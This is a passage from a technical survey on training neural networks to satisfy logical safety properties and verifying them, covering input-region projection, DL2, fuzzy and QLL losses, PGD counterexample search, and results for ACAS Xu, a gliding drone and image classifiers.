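q − (max(0, a·q − b) / ‖a‖²) a

Here a has −1 for v_own, 1 for v_int and 0 elsewhere, and b is 0. If the intruder is faster by d, the formula raises the ownship's speed and lowers the intruder's by d/2 each. For example, an ownship speed of 1000 and an intruder speed of 1300 both become 1150.

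Unlike the result of clamping, this one depends on the units. If both speeds are normalised to run from 0 to 1, the nearest point becomes about (1137, 1137), because the ownship's range is slightly narrower. The condition also has to be converted, to 1200 z_int ≤ 100 + 1100 z_own. A programmer who writes z_int ≤ z_own instead would exclude an intruder at 580 feet per second behind an ownship at 600. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the problem's own terms and the numbers the network receives.

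Changing variables can avoid the half-space. If t is the intruder's speed as a fraction of the ownship's, then v_int = t · v_own, and the region is the box 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 0 ≤ t ≤ 1. A search over v_own and t needs only clamping to stay in the region. But the product t · v_own is not linear, so a verifier for ReLU networks could not use this form directly.

### Two projections in a row

The speeds must also stay within their ranges, so the region is the intersection of a box and a half-space. Applying the two projections one after the other does not always give the nearest point of the intersection.

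Suppose both aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second and a step raises only the intruder's speed, to 1,300. Clamping lowers it to 1,200, and the half-space projection then gives (1100, 1100). The allowed point nearest to the unclamped speeds is (1150, 1150). The results differ because clamping removes 100 feet per second from the intruder's speed before the half-space projection splits the remaining difference between the two aircraft.

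Reversing the order fixes this case but breaks others. If a step moves the point from (100, 100) to (0, 150), the first projection gives (75, 75). The second gives (100, 75), because the ownship's minimum speed is 100. The nearest allowed point is (100, 100), where the step started. The projections therefore lower the intruder's speed from 100 to 75, even though the step raised it to 150.

The result can even lie outside the region. If the ownship's speed could not exceed 600, clamping followed by the half-space projection could turn (600, 1200) into (900, 900). This is the more serious failure, because the property does not apply to inputs outside the region, so a violation found there is not a counterexample.

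A correct method for one box and one half-space clamps q − λa instead of q, increasing λ from zero until the half-space condition holds. The program can find this λ by bisection. The two examples above need λ = 150 and λ = 50.

The same problem affects robustness around data points. Measured by the largest change in any pixel, an epsilon-ball is a box, and its intersection with the valid pixel range is a smaller box, so clamping is exact. If distance is measured as ordinary straight-line length, the projection onto a ball with centre c is

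c + min(1, ε/‖q − c‖) (q − c)

and clamping to the pixel range afterwards may not give the nearest point.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) studies balls that limit the sum of all pixel changes. For example, an image has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, the total change may be at most 0.4, and a step lands on (1.5, 0.9). Projecting onto the ball gives (1.2, 0.6), and clamping then gives (1.0, 0.6), which uses only half of the permitted change. The allowed point nearest to (1.5, 0.9) is (1.0, 0.8). Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clamping never lands farther from the original image than the exact projection, and often lands closer, so the search for counterexamples cannot reach some parts of the region. They also give an exact method that takes essentially as long as projecting onto the ball alone. In their tests on photograph classifiers, the exact projection made the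 search stronger in almost all cases. A weaker search finds fewer counterexamples and makes the network look safer than it is.

A region with several sloping boundaries is a polytope, the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. Projecting a point q onto it has no simple formula, so the program has to minimise ‖z − q‖² over all z with Az ≤ b. This is a quadratic program, a standard problem with reliable solvers. The search needs a projection after every step, so the computation adds up. Flinkow and colleagues used 50 steps and 80 random restarts in their drone experiment, or 4,000 projections for each search.

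### The gliding drone

Relational conditions like v_int ≤ v_own arise naturally in control problems. In the problem Kessler and colleagues study, a network should steer a gliding drone along the line y = −x, where x is the horizontal position and y the height. Their first property requires the network to pitch the drone down whenever y ≥ −x + y*, where y* is a chosen vertical distance from the line, and the second requires it to pitch the drone up whenever y ≤ −x − y*. In both conditions, the limit on y depends on x.

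Flinkow and colleagues' method needs constant bounds, so they replaced x in these conditions with x₀, the horizontal position of a data point. With y* = 2, the first condition becomes y ≥ 2 − x₀, a fixed bound for each data point. But the formula as written does not limit x itself. For a data point at x₀ = 20, the box contains every input with y ≥ −18, including a drone at x = 5 and y = −15. This drone is 10 metres below the line, and the property would require the network to pitch it down.

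Holding x at x₀ during the search would solve the problem, because each box would be a thin slice of the true half-space. The experiments may have done this, since a network trained without the property satisfied it on 97% of random inputs. The slices would still leave gaps between data points.

Relational regions can also be empty without it being obvious. A box is empty only if some lower bound exceeds its upper bound, but a region with sloping boundaries can be empty even when each bound looks reasonable on its own. In the ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list for the drone, x runs from 0.48 to 41.71 metres and y from −41.68 to 4.20, so no input lies more than 45.91 metres above the line or 41.20 metres below it. Kessler and colleagues looked for the smallest y* at which a verifier could prove each property. They found 46 for the first property with an ordinarily trained network, and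 42 for the second property with all four networks they tried. These are the smallest whole numbers at which the regions are empty, so the proofs probably provide no information about the networks.

Clamping does not reveal an empty box either, as another of the drone properties shows. The property applies to a drone that is "moving fast", which Kessler and colleagues define as a local y-velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second. Flinkow and colleagues put the same bound on the local x-velocity, which ranges from 0.97 to 3.49, so the box is empty. Clamping with a lower bound of 0.97 and an upper bound of −0.3 returns −0.3 for every input and gives no error. Every network satisfies a property over an empty region, but the network trained without the property failed all of their tests, so the tests must have used other inputs. A program should check that l ≤ u in every coordinate before it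 starts a search. For a polytope, it should solve a linear program to check that some input satisfies all the inequalities.

### Boxes or tighter shapes

Sometimes no formula describes the region, and researchers have to draw it around examples. *NLP Verification* (2024) converts a question such as "Are you a robot?" and several rewordings into vectors, and takes the smallest and largest value in each coordinate as the bounds of a box. The box usually contains many points that are far from any of the sentences. The convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains all the sentence vectors, is tighter. Zonotopes are between the two. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of vectors, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1.

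The computation needed to enclose p points in m dimensions grows like m for a box, m · p for a zonotope and p^(m/2) for a convex hull. With 100 points, p^(m/2) is a million in 6 dimensions and 10³⁰ in 30. *NLP Verification* therefore calls hulls infeasible in high dimensions. It also rejects zonotopes, because most leading verifiers do not accept them, whereas all accept boxes.

Three adjustments make the boxes tighter. The first rotates the coordinates to align with the directions in which the data vary most. If points lie in a strip of length 1.4 and width 0.1 along a diagonal, an upright box around them has an area of about 1, but a rotated one has an area of 0.14. The network's first layer can include the rotation, as it can include rescaling. The second adjustment groups the sentences into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The third shrinks a box until it contains no sentence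 of the wrong class. This moves only one side of the box, by the smallest possible amount, so rewordings of the excluded sentence may remain inside. If the network classifies these correctly, no verifier can prove the property for that box.

Flinkow and colleagues mention the computation that convex hulls require when they explain why their method does not cover the drone's original properties. A program needs that computation when it has to construct the region from points, but the drone's condition is already an inequality, and projecting onto one half-space takes little more work than clamping. With only five or six inputs, as in ACAS Xu and the drone, even a small quadratic program is often practical to solve.

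Verifiers also limit which input regions can be used. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex for any conjunction of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, including sloping boundaries, and Kessler and colleagues could use its successor Marabou for the drone. Kessler and colleagues warn that not every verifier in the yearly competition could handle such properties, because many work by passing a box or another fixed shape through the network's layers. Boniol and colleagues avoided the problem by checking their eleventh property on the lookup tables instead of the networks, and it held for all five tables.

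## Finding the worst input in a region and training on it

Once a program can represent an input region and project onto it, each training update has three steps. The program measures how badly an output violates the postcondition, searches the region for the input with the worst violation, and changes the weights to reduce the violation there while keeping the loss on the data low. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes this procedure for any property of the form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). Each step can go wrong in ways that make an unsafe network look safe.

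### Turning the postcondition into a loss

The DL2 system of Fischer and colleagues turns a formula into a number that is zero when the formula is true and positive otherwise. It builds the number from the smallest parts of the formula upwards:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | ξ if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| a < b | max(a − b, 0), plus ξ if a = b |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
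| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

The constant ξ is positive, and Fischer and colleagues set it to 1. DL2 has no rule for "not", so it rewrites the formula to remove it. For example, "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a", and "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B", whose parts are rewritten in turn.

A sum of losses is zero only if both are zero, which matches "and", while a product is zero if either is, which matches "or". A summary table in the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps these two rules. With the rules swapped, "A and B" would have zero loss as soon as A was true. The loss for property 3, which has four alternatives joined by "or", would be zero only when COC scored higher than all four turns, so training would make COC the worst advisory instead of just not the best. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024)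 gives the rules as Fischer and colleagues defined them.

Suppose that at some input in the property 3 box, the network's scores are 0.2 for COC, 0.5 for weak left, 0.6 for weak right, 0.4 for strong left and 0.9 for strong right. The lowest score is best, so the network advises COC and breaks the property. The postcondition requires at least one turn to score lower than COC. The four comparisons fail by 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, and DL2 multiplies these gaps:

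0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0168

A simpler loss is COC's lead over the next-best advisory, which is the smallest gap, 0.2. This lead is the quantity v in the objective for a fixed box.

Fischer and colleagues prove that DL2's loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object that this is of little use because losses are never exactly zero in practice. At a single input, the objection is too strong, since max(a − b, 0) is exactly zero whenever a is below b. But the theorem does not establish which of two positive losses is the worse violation, and the product can rank them wrongly. If the gaps were 0.1, 1, 1 and 1, the product would be 0.1, six times as high as in the example, although COC's lead would be only half as large.

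### Product, minimum and soft minimum

The gradient determines how training changes the scores. With the minimum, only the scores of COC and strong left, the turn closest to overtaking COC, have a non-zero gradient. With the product, every turn's score has a non-zero gradient, which is larger when the gap is smaller.

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (May 2026) proposes a compromise called QLL. For "or" it uses a soft minimum. For gaps g₁ to g₄ this is

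−(1/p) ln(e^(−p g₁) + e^(−p g₂) + e^(−p g₃) + e^(−p g₄))

where p sets the hardness. As p grows, the result approaches the ordinary minimum. For "and", QLL uses a soft maximum, which gives the largest share of the gradient to the condition with the worst violation. The table compares the three losses on the example, using p = 5, one of the values tested in the QLL paper.

| | Product | Minimum | Soft minimum (p = 5) |
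|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0168 | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| Gradient for strong left (gap 0.2) | 0.084 | 1 | 0.486 |
| Gradient for weak left (gap 0.3) | 0.056 | 0 | 0.295 |
| Gradient for weak right (gap 0.4) | 0.042 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Gradient for strong right (gap 0.7) | 0.024 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Gradient for COC | −0.206 | −1 | −1 |
| Loss with all gaps ten times smaller | 0.00000168 | 0.02 | −0.238 |
| Gradient for COC with all gaps ten times smaller | −0.000206 | −1 | −1 |

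A negative gradient means raising the score lowers the loss. COC has the largest gradient in every column because raising its score narrows all four gaps.

When all gaps shrink tenfold, the minimum also shrinks tenfold but its gradient stays the same. The product shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and its gradient by a factor of 1,000, so the property gives almost no training signal while COC is still the advisory. Changing the units of the scores can have the same effect. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the advisory but makes the product 10,000 times smaller, so a weight that had balanced it against the data loss would be far too low. The problem arises only when several gaps shrink together. If only strong left approaches COC, the product's gradient with respect to that score stays at 0.084.

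The soft minimum keeps a total gradient of 1, but its value can have the wrong sign. With the smaller gaps it is −0.238, and QLL counts a loss of zero or below as true, so it treats the property as satisfied even though COC is still the lowest score. With p = 1, even the original example gives about −1.0. The paper proves that the sign of the loss agrees with the logic only in the limit of infinite p. At finite p, the soft minimum of four gaps can be lower than the true minimum by up to ln 4 / p, which is 0.28 for p = 5. A program that trains with the soft minimum should therefore compare the scores directly to decide whether an input is a counterexample.

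QLL also keeps the sign of each comparison, whereas DL2 replaces negative values with zero. Once COC is no longer the lowest score, DL2's loss stops affecting the weights. QLL's loss continues to fall as COC's score rises, which builds a margin of safety but may move the scores further from the data than the property requires. DL2 users can get a fixed margin by writing it into the formula. For example, one image constraint that Fischer and colleagues test requires the score for "truck" to exceed the score for "dog" by at least δ on pictures of cars.

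Losses can also come from fuzzy logics, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan define the truth of a ≤ b as 1 − max(a − b, 0)/(|a| + |b|), which does not depend on the units. In the example, the four comparisons have truth 0.67 for strong left, 0.57 for weak left, 0.50 for weak right and 0.36 for strong right. Gödel logic takes the largest value for "or", so the loss is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Łukasiewicz logic adds the values and caps the sum at 1. Here the sum is 2.1, so the formula counts as completely true, with zero loss and zero gradient, although none of the four comparisons holds. Fischer and colleagues raise a similar objection to an older system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, whose loss can also be flat at points that do not satisfy the formula.

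Even if the precondition does not depend on the network, training can satisfy a postcondition containing an "if … then" by making its "if" part false. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained image classifiers on rules such as "if the probability of cat is at least δ, then dog is at least as likely as frog". With five of the fuzzy logics, the networks learned to give low probabilities to the classes named in the "if" parts, even when those classes were correct. Accuracy fell from 63% to between 13% and 19%. Property 3 avoids this problem because its postcondition is a plain "or" of comparisons.

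### Searching the region

Fischer and colleagues' training algorithm first splits the formula into a convex set of inputs and the remaining conditions. For each batch of data, it runs PGD inside the set to find an input that violates the formula, then updates the weights to lower the loss at that input.

The search and the update use different losses. The search minimises the loss of the negated formula, which for property 3 says that COC scores no higher than any turn. Suppose the score for COC is 0.6 and the others are as before, so the property holds. The product loss is zero and flat there, so a gradient search to increase it could not leave its starting point. The loss of the negated formula is 0.1 for weak left plus 0.2 for strong left, and following its gradient to reduce it moves the input towards a violation.

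Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan describe the search as maximising the loss of the formula itself, which has this flat area when the loss is DL2's. The negated loss is zero at every counterexample, so it does not guide the search towards larger violations. The satisfaction function of Boetius and colleagues avoids both problems. Reversing its sign gives a signed margin m(x) that is positive when the property is violated. For property 3, m(x) is the lowest score of the four turns minus the score of COC. The margin is 0.2 in the original example and −0.2 when COC scores 0.6. It has a slope on both sides of zero, and its maximum over the box is the worst violation.

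As printed, Fischer and colleagues' weight update uses the loss of the whole implication, including the precondition. By the "or" rule, this multiplies the violation by the input's distances from the faces of the box, so a counterexample just inside a face would add little to the loss. Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 objective avoids this by using the precondition only to define the region and the postcondition only to define the loss.

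PGD on the property 3 box works as follows:

1. Draw a random input in the box.
2. Run the network on it and compute m.
3. Compute the gradient of m with respect to the five inputs, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Move each input by a fraction α of the box's width, in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clamp the result into the box.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and remember the input with the highest m.
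6. Start again from other random inputs and return the best one found.

Suppose α = 0.1, the search starts at the centre of the box, and m increases as the distance and ψ decrease and as θ and both aircraft's speeds increase. One step changes the distance from 1,650 to 1,620 feet, θ from 0 to 0.012 radians, ψ from 3.121 to 3.117 radians, the ownship's speed from 1,090 to 1,112 feet per second and the intruder's from 1,080 to 1,104. If the signs of the gradient stay the same, the search reaches a corner of the box after five steps. The box has only 32 corners, so the program can also check them all quickly.

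The worst input is not always at a corner. When an intruder is straight ahead, left and right turns are about equally good, so the lowest turn score may switch between them near θ = 0. COC's lead can be greatest exactly at the switch. With a fixed step of 0.012 radians, a search at θ = 0.005 would jump to −0.007, then back to 0.005, and never get closer to 0 than 0.005. AutoPGD, by Croce and Hein, reduces the step size when progress stalls and continues from the best input so far. Users choose the number of steps but not the step size.

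The number of search steps and restarts varies widely. Fischer and colleagues used 5 to 50 steps. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used 20 to 40 steps with 3 to 70 restarts, and doubled the steps when they tested the trained networks. The QLL experiments used 20 or 30 steps with two or three restarts. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the search takes up most of the training time. Fischer and colleagues estimate that training with searches takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training, but their measured times per epoch (one pass through the training data) range from about 2 to 61 times as long. They attribute the extra time to projection. But for a box, projection is just clamping, and computing gradients takes most of the work.

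### One region for the whole batch

The worst violation over a fixed region is the same for every data point, so a batch of 512 points gives one search problem, whereas robustness training would give 512. The points differ at most in where their searches start.

Random starting points inside the box cover it much better than data points clamped to it. Most points in a random sample of ACAS Xu inputs lie far outside the box, and clamping moves them to its edge. If the sample is uniform, about 60% of the points land on two of the box's 32 corners, those with the largest distance, the smallest ψ and the lowest speeds.

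The number of starts also no longer has to depend on the batch size. A program that ran 80 restarts of 50 steps for each of 512 data points would compute about two million gradients per update to solve a single problem in five variables. It could instead share a few hundred starts across the whole batch. Because one update changes the weights only slightly, some searches could also start from the counterexamples found in the previous update.

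The program then selects which results to train on. Using only the input with the highest m matches the objective, which contains the worst violation, but fixing that violation may leave others elsewhere in the box or create new ones. Averaging over all the results addresses several violations at once, but it weakens the signal when few searches succeed. If five of 512 searches find a violation of 0.2 and the rest find none, the average is about 0.002. Averaging only over the counterexamples avoids this.

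### Weighing the property against the data

The program treats the counterexample x* as fixed when it updates the weights, ignoring how the update would move the worst input. It computes the gradient of the property loss at x* with respect to the weights and adds the gradient of the data loss, using a factor to balance the two.

Fischer and colleagues chose the weight of the property by hand for each experiment, from 0.01 to 0.2 when all images had labels and 0.6 when only some did. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan tried a grid of weights in an earlier study and found it slow and unlikely to give the best values. It also made their comparison of logics unfair, since a logic could do badly just because its weight was wrong.

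They therefore switched to GradNorm, a method for networks that learn several tasks at once. GradNorm measures the length of each weighted loss's gradient, Gᵢ, and the average length Ḡ. It also measures how much of each loss remains since the start of training, relative to the other losses, as a ratio rᵢ. It then adjusts the weights to bring each Gᵢ close to

Ḡ · rᵢ^α

so a loss that has improved more slowly than the others gets a larger gradient. The exponent α sets how strongly the method favours such losses, and with α = 0 all gradients should have the same length. One difficulty is that the property loss may be zero at the start, if the first searches find no counterexample. The ratio is then undefined, and the program needs a rule for this case.

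QLL's experiments use a simpler formula. At each update, the weight of the property is

λ = 0.5 × (length of the data gradient) / (length of the property gradient)

so the weighted property gradient is always half as long as the data gradient. This largely removes the problem of scale in DL2's product, since a gradient that becomes 1,000 times smaller gets a weight 1,000 times larger. The weight cannot help when the gradient is exactly zero.

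The factor 0.5 also gives the data loss priority when the two losses conflict. If φ is the angle between their gradients, a small step of plain gradient descent changes the property loss in proportion to −(cos φ + 0.5) and the data loss in proportion to −(1 + 0.5 cos φ). The data loss therefore always falls, but the property loss rises when the angle is greater than 120 degrees. This calculation holds only roughly for QLL's experiments, which use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Giving the property priority over the data would require a factor above 1, or a method that treats the property as a constraint.

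### Several properties at once

A network usually has to satisfy more than one property. The ACAS Xu network for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0 must satisfy five of the ten properties (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6). Property 6 covers two input boxes, so each update needs six searches, one per box. Joining the properties with "and" in a single formula would not reduce the number of searches, because an input that violates property 3 lies in a different region from one that violates property 5.

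The losses also differ in scale. Property 1 limits the score of COC to 1,500, while property 3 compares scores with each other, so typical violations of one may be many times larger than those of the other. GradNorm can treat each property as a separate task with its own weight. Flinkow and colleagues did not test this in their drone experiment, where they trained for each of the four properties separately.

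When regions overlap, their postconditions must be compatible. Properties 1 and 6 both apply to some distant, slow intruders, and a network can satisfy both because COC's score can be the lowest of the five and also at most 1,500. If one property required COC and another ruled it out for the same input, the two losses would pull the weights in opposite directions, and no weighting of the losses could remove both violations.

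### How the search fails

The loss at the input that PGD finds is a lower bound on the worst loss in the region, so training can reduce this loss while the true worst loss remains high.

PGD follows the slope from its starting point, so it can stop at a local maximum, an input that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the region. Restarts help if enough starting points lead to a counterexample. If 1% of the box leads to one, 80 random starts fail to find it 45% of the time, and 512 starts fail 0.6% of the time. If only 0.1% of the box does, 512 starts still fail 60% of the time. Training makes counterexamples harder to find, because it tends to remove the easy ones first.

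The search stops where the gradient is zero. The loss can cause this, as DL2's product does where the property holds, and so can the network, when all ReLUs on the path from an input to the scores output zero. A tiny nonzero gradient is less of a problem for the search than for the weight update, because the search takes sign steps, whose length doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

A search can also fail in the same way during training and testing. The QLL paper reports an experiment in which a network for handwritten digits was trained with Gödel logic. A PGD search based on the same logic found no counterexample for 94.7% of the test images, but a search using QLL's loss found one for all but 0.3%. The network had only become hard to attack with the Gödel loss. Tests should therefore include at least one loss not used in training.

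These problems are worse in large regions. The region of property 7 is the entire input space, so α = 0.1 gives a step of 6,076 feet in distance, 20 times the width of the property 3 box. The search could jump over a small group of counterexamples. Random starts also become sparse. Putting one start in each cell of a grid that divides every input range into ten parts would take 100,000 starts. Splitting the region into smaller boxes and searching each one gives smaller steps, but the number of boxes grows just as quickly.

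### Exact search

A solver can find the true worst input in a box, because for a ReLU network the problem consists of linear conditions and yes-or-no choices. Take a ReLU with input z and output y, where z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. Let d be a variable that is either 0 or 1. The conditions

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

force y to be zero when d = 0 and equal to z when d = 1. For property 3, the solver adds a variable t that is at most each of the four turn scores, then maximises t − score(COC). The result is the highest value of m in the box. If it is below zero, the property holds everywhere in the box, apart from possible rounding errors in the solver.

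Verification is slow because each ReLU whose input can change sign within the region needs its own choice of d, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Fewer of them can change sign in a smaller box. Verifiers have become faster since Reluplex, but they are still far slower than PGD. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan checked 500 images at five ball sizes for each of three small networks, which took almost 19 hours, or about nine seconds per query. They stopped each query after 30 seconds, which at the largest ball size left 144 of the 500 queries unresolved for the network trained with DL2 and 207 for the one trained with fuzzy logic.

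At nine seconds per search, one pass through the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits would take more than six days if the searches ran one after another. A fixed region takes much less time because one exact search serves the entire batch. For one property, the searches would add two and a half hours over 1,000 updates. Searching the ACAS Xu regions, especially the large ones, may take longer than searching an image ball.

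Exact search can still be too slow when each update needs a new counterexample. *SMiLE* (2025) extends the work of Francobaldi and Lombardi to properties that compare two inputs. The original method always used a complete search, which *SMiLE* reports was impractical in its setting. *SMiLE*'s training loss combines the error on the data, the violation at the current counterexample and a penalty that stops the learned box from degenerating. The paper also notes that if a tiny change in the weights resolves a counterexample, the program has to search for a new one almost immediately.

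This suggests using PGD for most updates and running a solver at intervals, for example once per epoch, to look for violations that PGD has missed. The program can save these violations and train on them along with new ones, much as solver-based repair methods do. A proof found during training covers only the current weights, and the next update may invalidate it, so the solver is useful mainly for its counterexamples until the weights are final.

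## How well trained networks satisfy their properties

There are three ways to check whether a trained network satisfies its property. Random-sample satisfaction is the share of randomly chosen inputs from the region whose outputs meet the postcondition. The other two use test cases, each of which is one region for one network. Adversarial satisfaction is the share of test cases in which a PGD search finds no counterexample, and verified satisfaction is the share in which a verifier proves the property. An image classifier has one test case per test image, because each image has its own epsilon-ball, whereas each ACAS Xu network has only one test case for property 3.

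A proof rules out every counterexample, so verified satisfaction can never exceed adversarial satisfaction on the same test cases. *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) tested classifiers that must not report two opposite faces of a die at once. For the network trained without the property, PGD found no counterexample for three of the 68 test images (4.4%), yet the verifier proved the property for ten. Either the attack and the verifier used different regions or versions of the property, or one figure is wrong.

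A network should satisfy its properties no more often on adversarial inputs than on random ones, but a weak adversarial search can produce the opposite result. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained an image classifier with Gödel logic on rules about similar classes. It satisfied the rules on 65% of random inputs and 86% of the inputs found by projected gradient descent (PGD), so random sampling exposed violations more often than the attack did.

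A network can also pass both tests and still break its property. Suppose the property requires f(x) ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 1, and the network is

f(x) = 2000 · (ReLU(x − 0.700) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.701) + ReLU(x − 0.702))

The output is zero except for a narrow peak between 0.700 and 0.702, where it rises to 2. It exceeds 1 on a stretch only 0.001 wide, so a random input passes 99.9% of the time. The slope outside the peak is zero, so PGD can find the peak only if one of its starting points lands on it, and there is an 85% chance that 80 random starts all miss it. A verifier has only four combinations of active ReLUs to consider and immediately finds the counterexample x = 0.701.

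### The gliding drone under attack

The drone experiment by Flinkow and colleagues measured random-sample and adversarial satisfaction. The network has six inputs (two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the position x and y) and two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs. Its output, between 0.181 and 0.193, sets the drone's centre of mass. Values of 0.187 or more pitch the drone down, and values of 0.187 or less pitch it up. The four properties are:

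1. If the drone is at least 2 metres above the line y = −x, the output is at least 0.187.
2. If it is within 2 metres of the line and its pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747 radians, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. If it is up to 2 metres above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187.
4. If it is within 2 metres of the line, the output differs from the output at a nearby data point by at most 0.3 times the distance between the two inputs.

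They trained a separate network for each property and logic, for 100 epochs, with 50 PGD steps and 80 restarts per search. The error in the table is the root mean square difference from the target outputs, in thousandths.

| Property | Loss for the property | Error | Random-sample satisfaction | Adversarial satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.36 | 96.88% | 34.38% |
| 1 | DL2 | 0.66 | 100% | 98.44% |
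| 1 | fuzzy logic | 0.69 | 100% | 98.44% |
| 2 | none | 0.36 | 23.44% | 0% |
| 2 | DL2 | 1.04 | 100% | 95.31% |
| 2 | Gödel, Łukasiewicz or Reichenbach | 1.08 | 100% | 82.81% |
| 2 | Yager | 1.12 | 100% | 85.94% |
| 3 | none | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | DL2 | 1.23 | 100% | 95.31% |
| 3 | fuzzy logic | 1.16 | 100% | 92.19% |
| 4 | none | 0.36 | 57.81% | 0% |
| 4 | DL2 | 1.85 | 100% | 71.88% |
| 4 | fuzzy logic | 2.17 | 100% | 93.75% |

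Training on the properties clearly changed the networks. But every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests there were 64 test cases, so the gap between DL2 and fuzzy logic on property 3 is probably two cases, 61 against 59.

Property 2 gives an idea of how large a gap can arise by chance. An output cannot be below 0.184 and above 0.19 at once, so one of the two comparisons is always completely true, and every fuzzy "and" returns the truth value of the other. The four fuzzy logics therefore compute the same loss, and Yager logic's two-case lead can only come from rounding or randomness in training. The gap on property 4, 60 cases against 46, is too large for the small test set to explain, but it could still come from one lucky or unlucky training run, since the table gives a single result for each setting.

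The adversarial figures may also be too high, because a search with a DL2 or fuzzy loss can only move from starting points that already violate the property. The ordinary network's low adversarial satisfaction on property 1 does not show that the gradient steps worked, because the random starts alone could have found the violations. If 3% of the inputs in a box violate the property, 80 random starts include at least one violation 91% of the time.

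A controller that always outputs 0.187 satisfies all four properties at every input, so the satisfaction figures do not show whether the drone can still steer. The error column is better evidence. If the errors are in the same units as the output, which has a range only 0.012 wide, they grew from 3% of that range to about 6% for property 1 and 15–18% for property 4. Property 4 requires smoothness, which pushes the network towards a constant output.

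### Attempts to prove the drone's properties

Flinkow and colleagues report no proofs for these networks. Kessler and colleagues used Marabou to try to verify controllers for the same drone, but their networks were much smaller, with hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 nodes. They trained the networks to imitate a conventional controller, using 24 states recorded from each of nine simulated flights that it steered.

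One rule requires the drone to pitch down when it is above the line. For the ordinary network, the proof of this rule covered only an empty region. Marabou could prove the rule only for heights of at least 30 metres after adversarial training or training with DL2, and at least 27 metres after training with Gödel logic, although training with the logics had used a height of 2 metres. The 27-metre region covers about 9% of the positions within the input ranges, measured by area in the x-y plane, and a drone that follows the line would never be there. Kessler and colleagues consider the thresholds too wide to be useful.

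The results for the other properties are mixed. Marabou could not prove that the output is intermediate near the line for either network tested, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training. For all four networks, including the ordinary one, it did prove the rule that a fast drone must pitch up, but Flinkow and colleagues' ordinary network violated their version of this rule on every random input. Both results may be right, because the networks and the speed conditions differ. Kessler and colleagues caution that they did not fully investigate training with logics, partly because the network structures differed and problems with Marabou remained unresolved.

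### Proofs for image classifiers

*Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, a conference-style poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, compares adversarial attacks with formal proofs on MNIST digits. The property requires the score of the correct class to be at least 3 throughout an ε-ball. Two networks were trained on this property, one with DL2 and one with fuzzy logic, and both reached 100% adversarial satisfaction. All the networks were trained at ε = 0.4 and verified at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4, verified satisfaction was 20.51% with DL2 and 9.22% with fuzzy logic.

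Even these percentages are too high as shares of the 500 images tested, because they exclude queries that reached the 30-second limit. The counts below include those queries and the results at 0.1 from the longer paper. Each cell gives the number of images proved, refuted by a counterexample, and unresolved.

| Loss for the property | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 195 / 196 / 109 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 0 / 500 / 0 |
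| DL2 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 73 / 283 / 144 |
| fuzzy logic | 498 / 1 / 1 | 368 / 29 / 103 | 157 / 144 / 199 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

For the network trained with DL2, the verifier found counterexamples for 283 images on which PGD had found none. For the network trained without the property, PGD found no counterexample for 80% of the test images, while the verifier found one for all 500. Because some queries were unresolved, it is also unclear which of the two logics did better. The share of images that satisfy the property at 0.4 lies between 14.6% and 43.4% for DL2 and between 5.4% and 46.8% for fuzzy logic.

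The flat loss probably explains much of this failure. DL2's loss has no slope wherever the score is at least 3, so PGD is little better than random sampling there. The experiments in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* support this explanation by attacking each network twice, once with the training loss and once with QLL's loss, which keeps its slope. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs. The threshold property again requires a minimum score for the correct class, and the top-class property requires the correct class to have the highest score.

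| Property and data | Loss for the property | Accuracy | Adversarial, training loss | Adversarial, QLL loss | Verified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | none | 97.6 | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | QLL | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Threshold, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | none | 87.4 | – | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| | DL2 | 87.0 | 100 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 17.8 |
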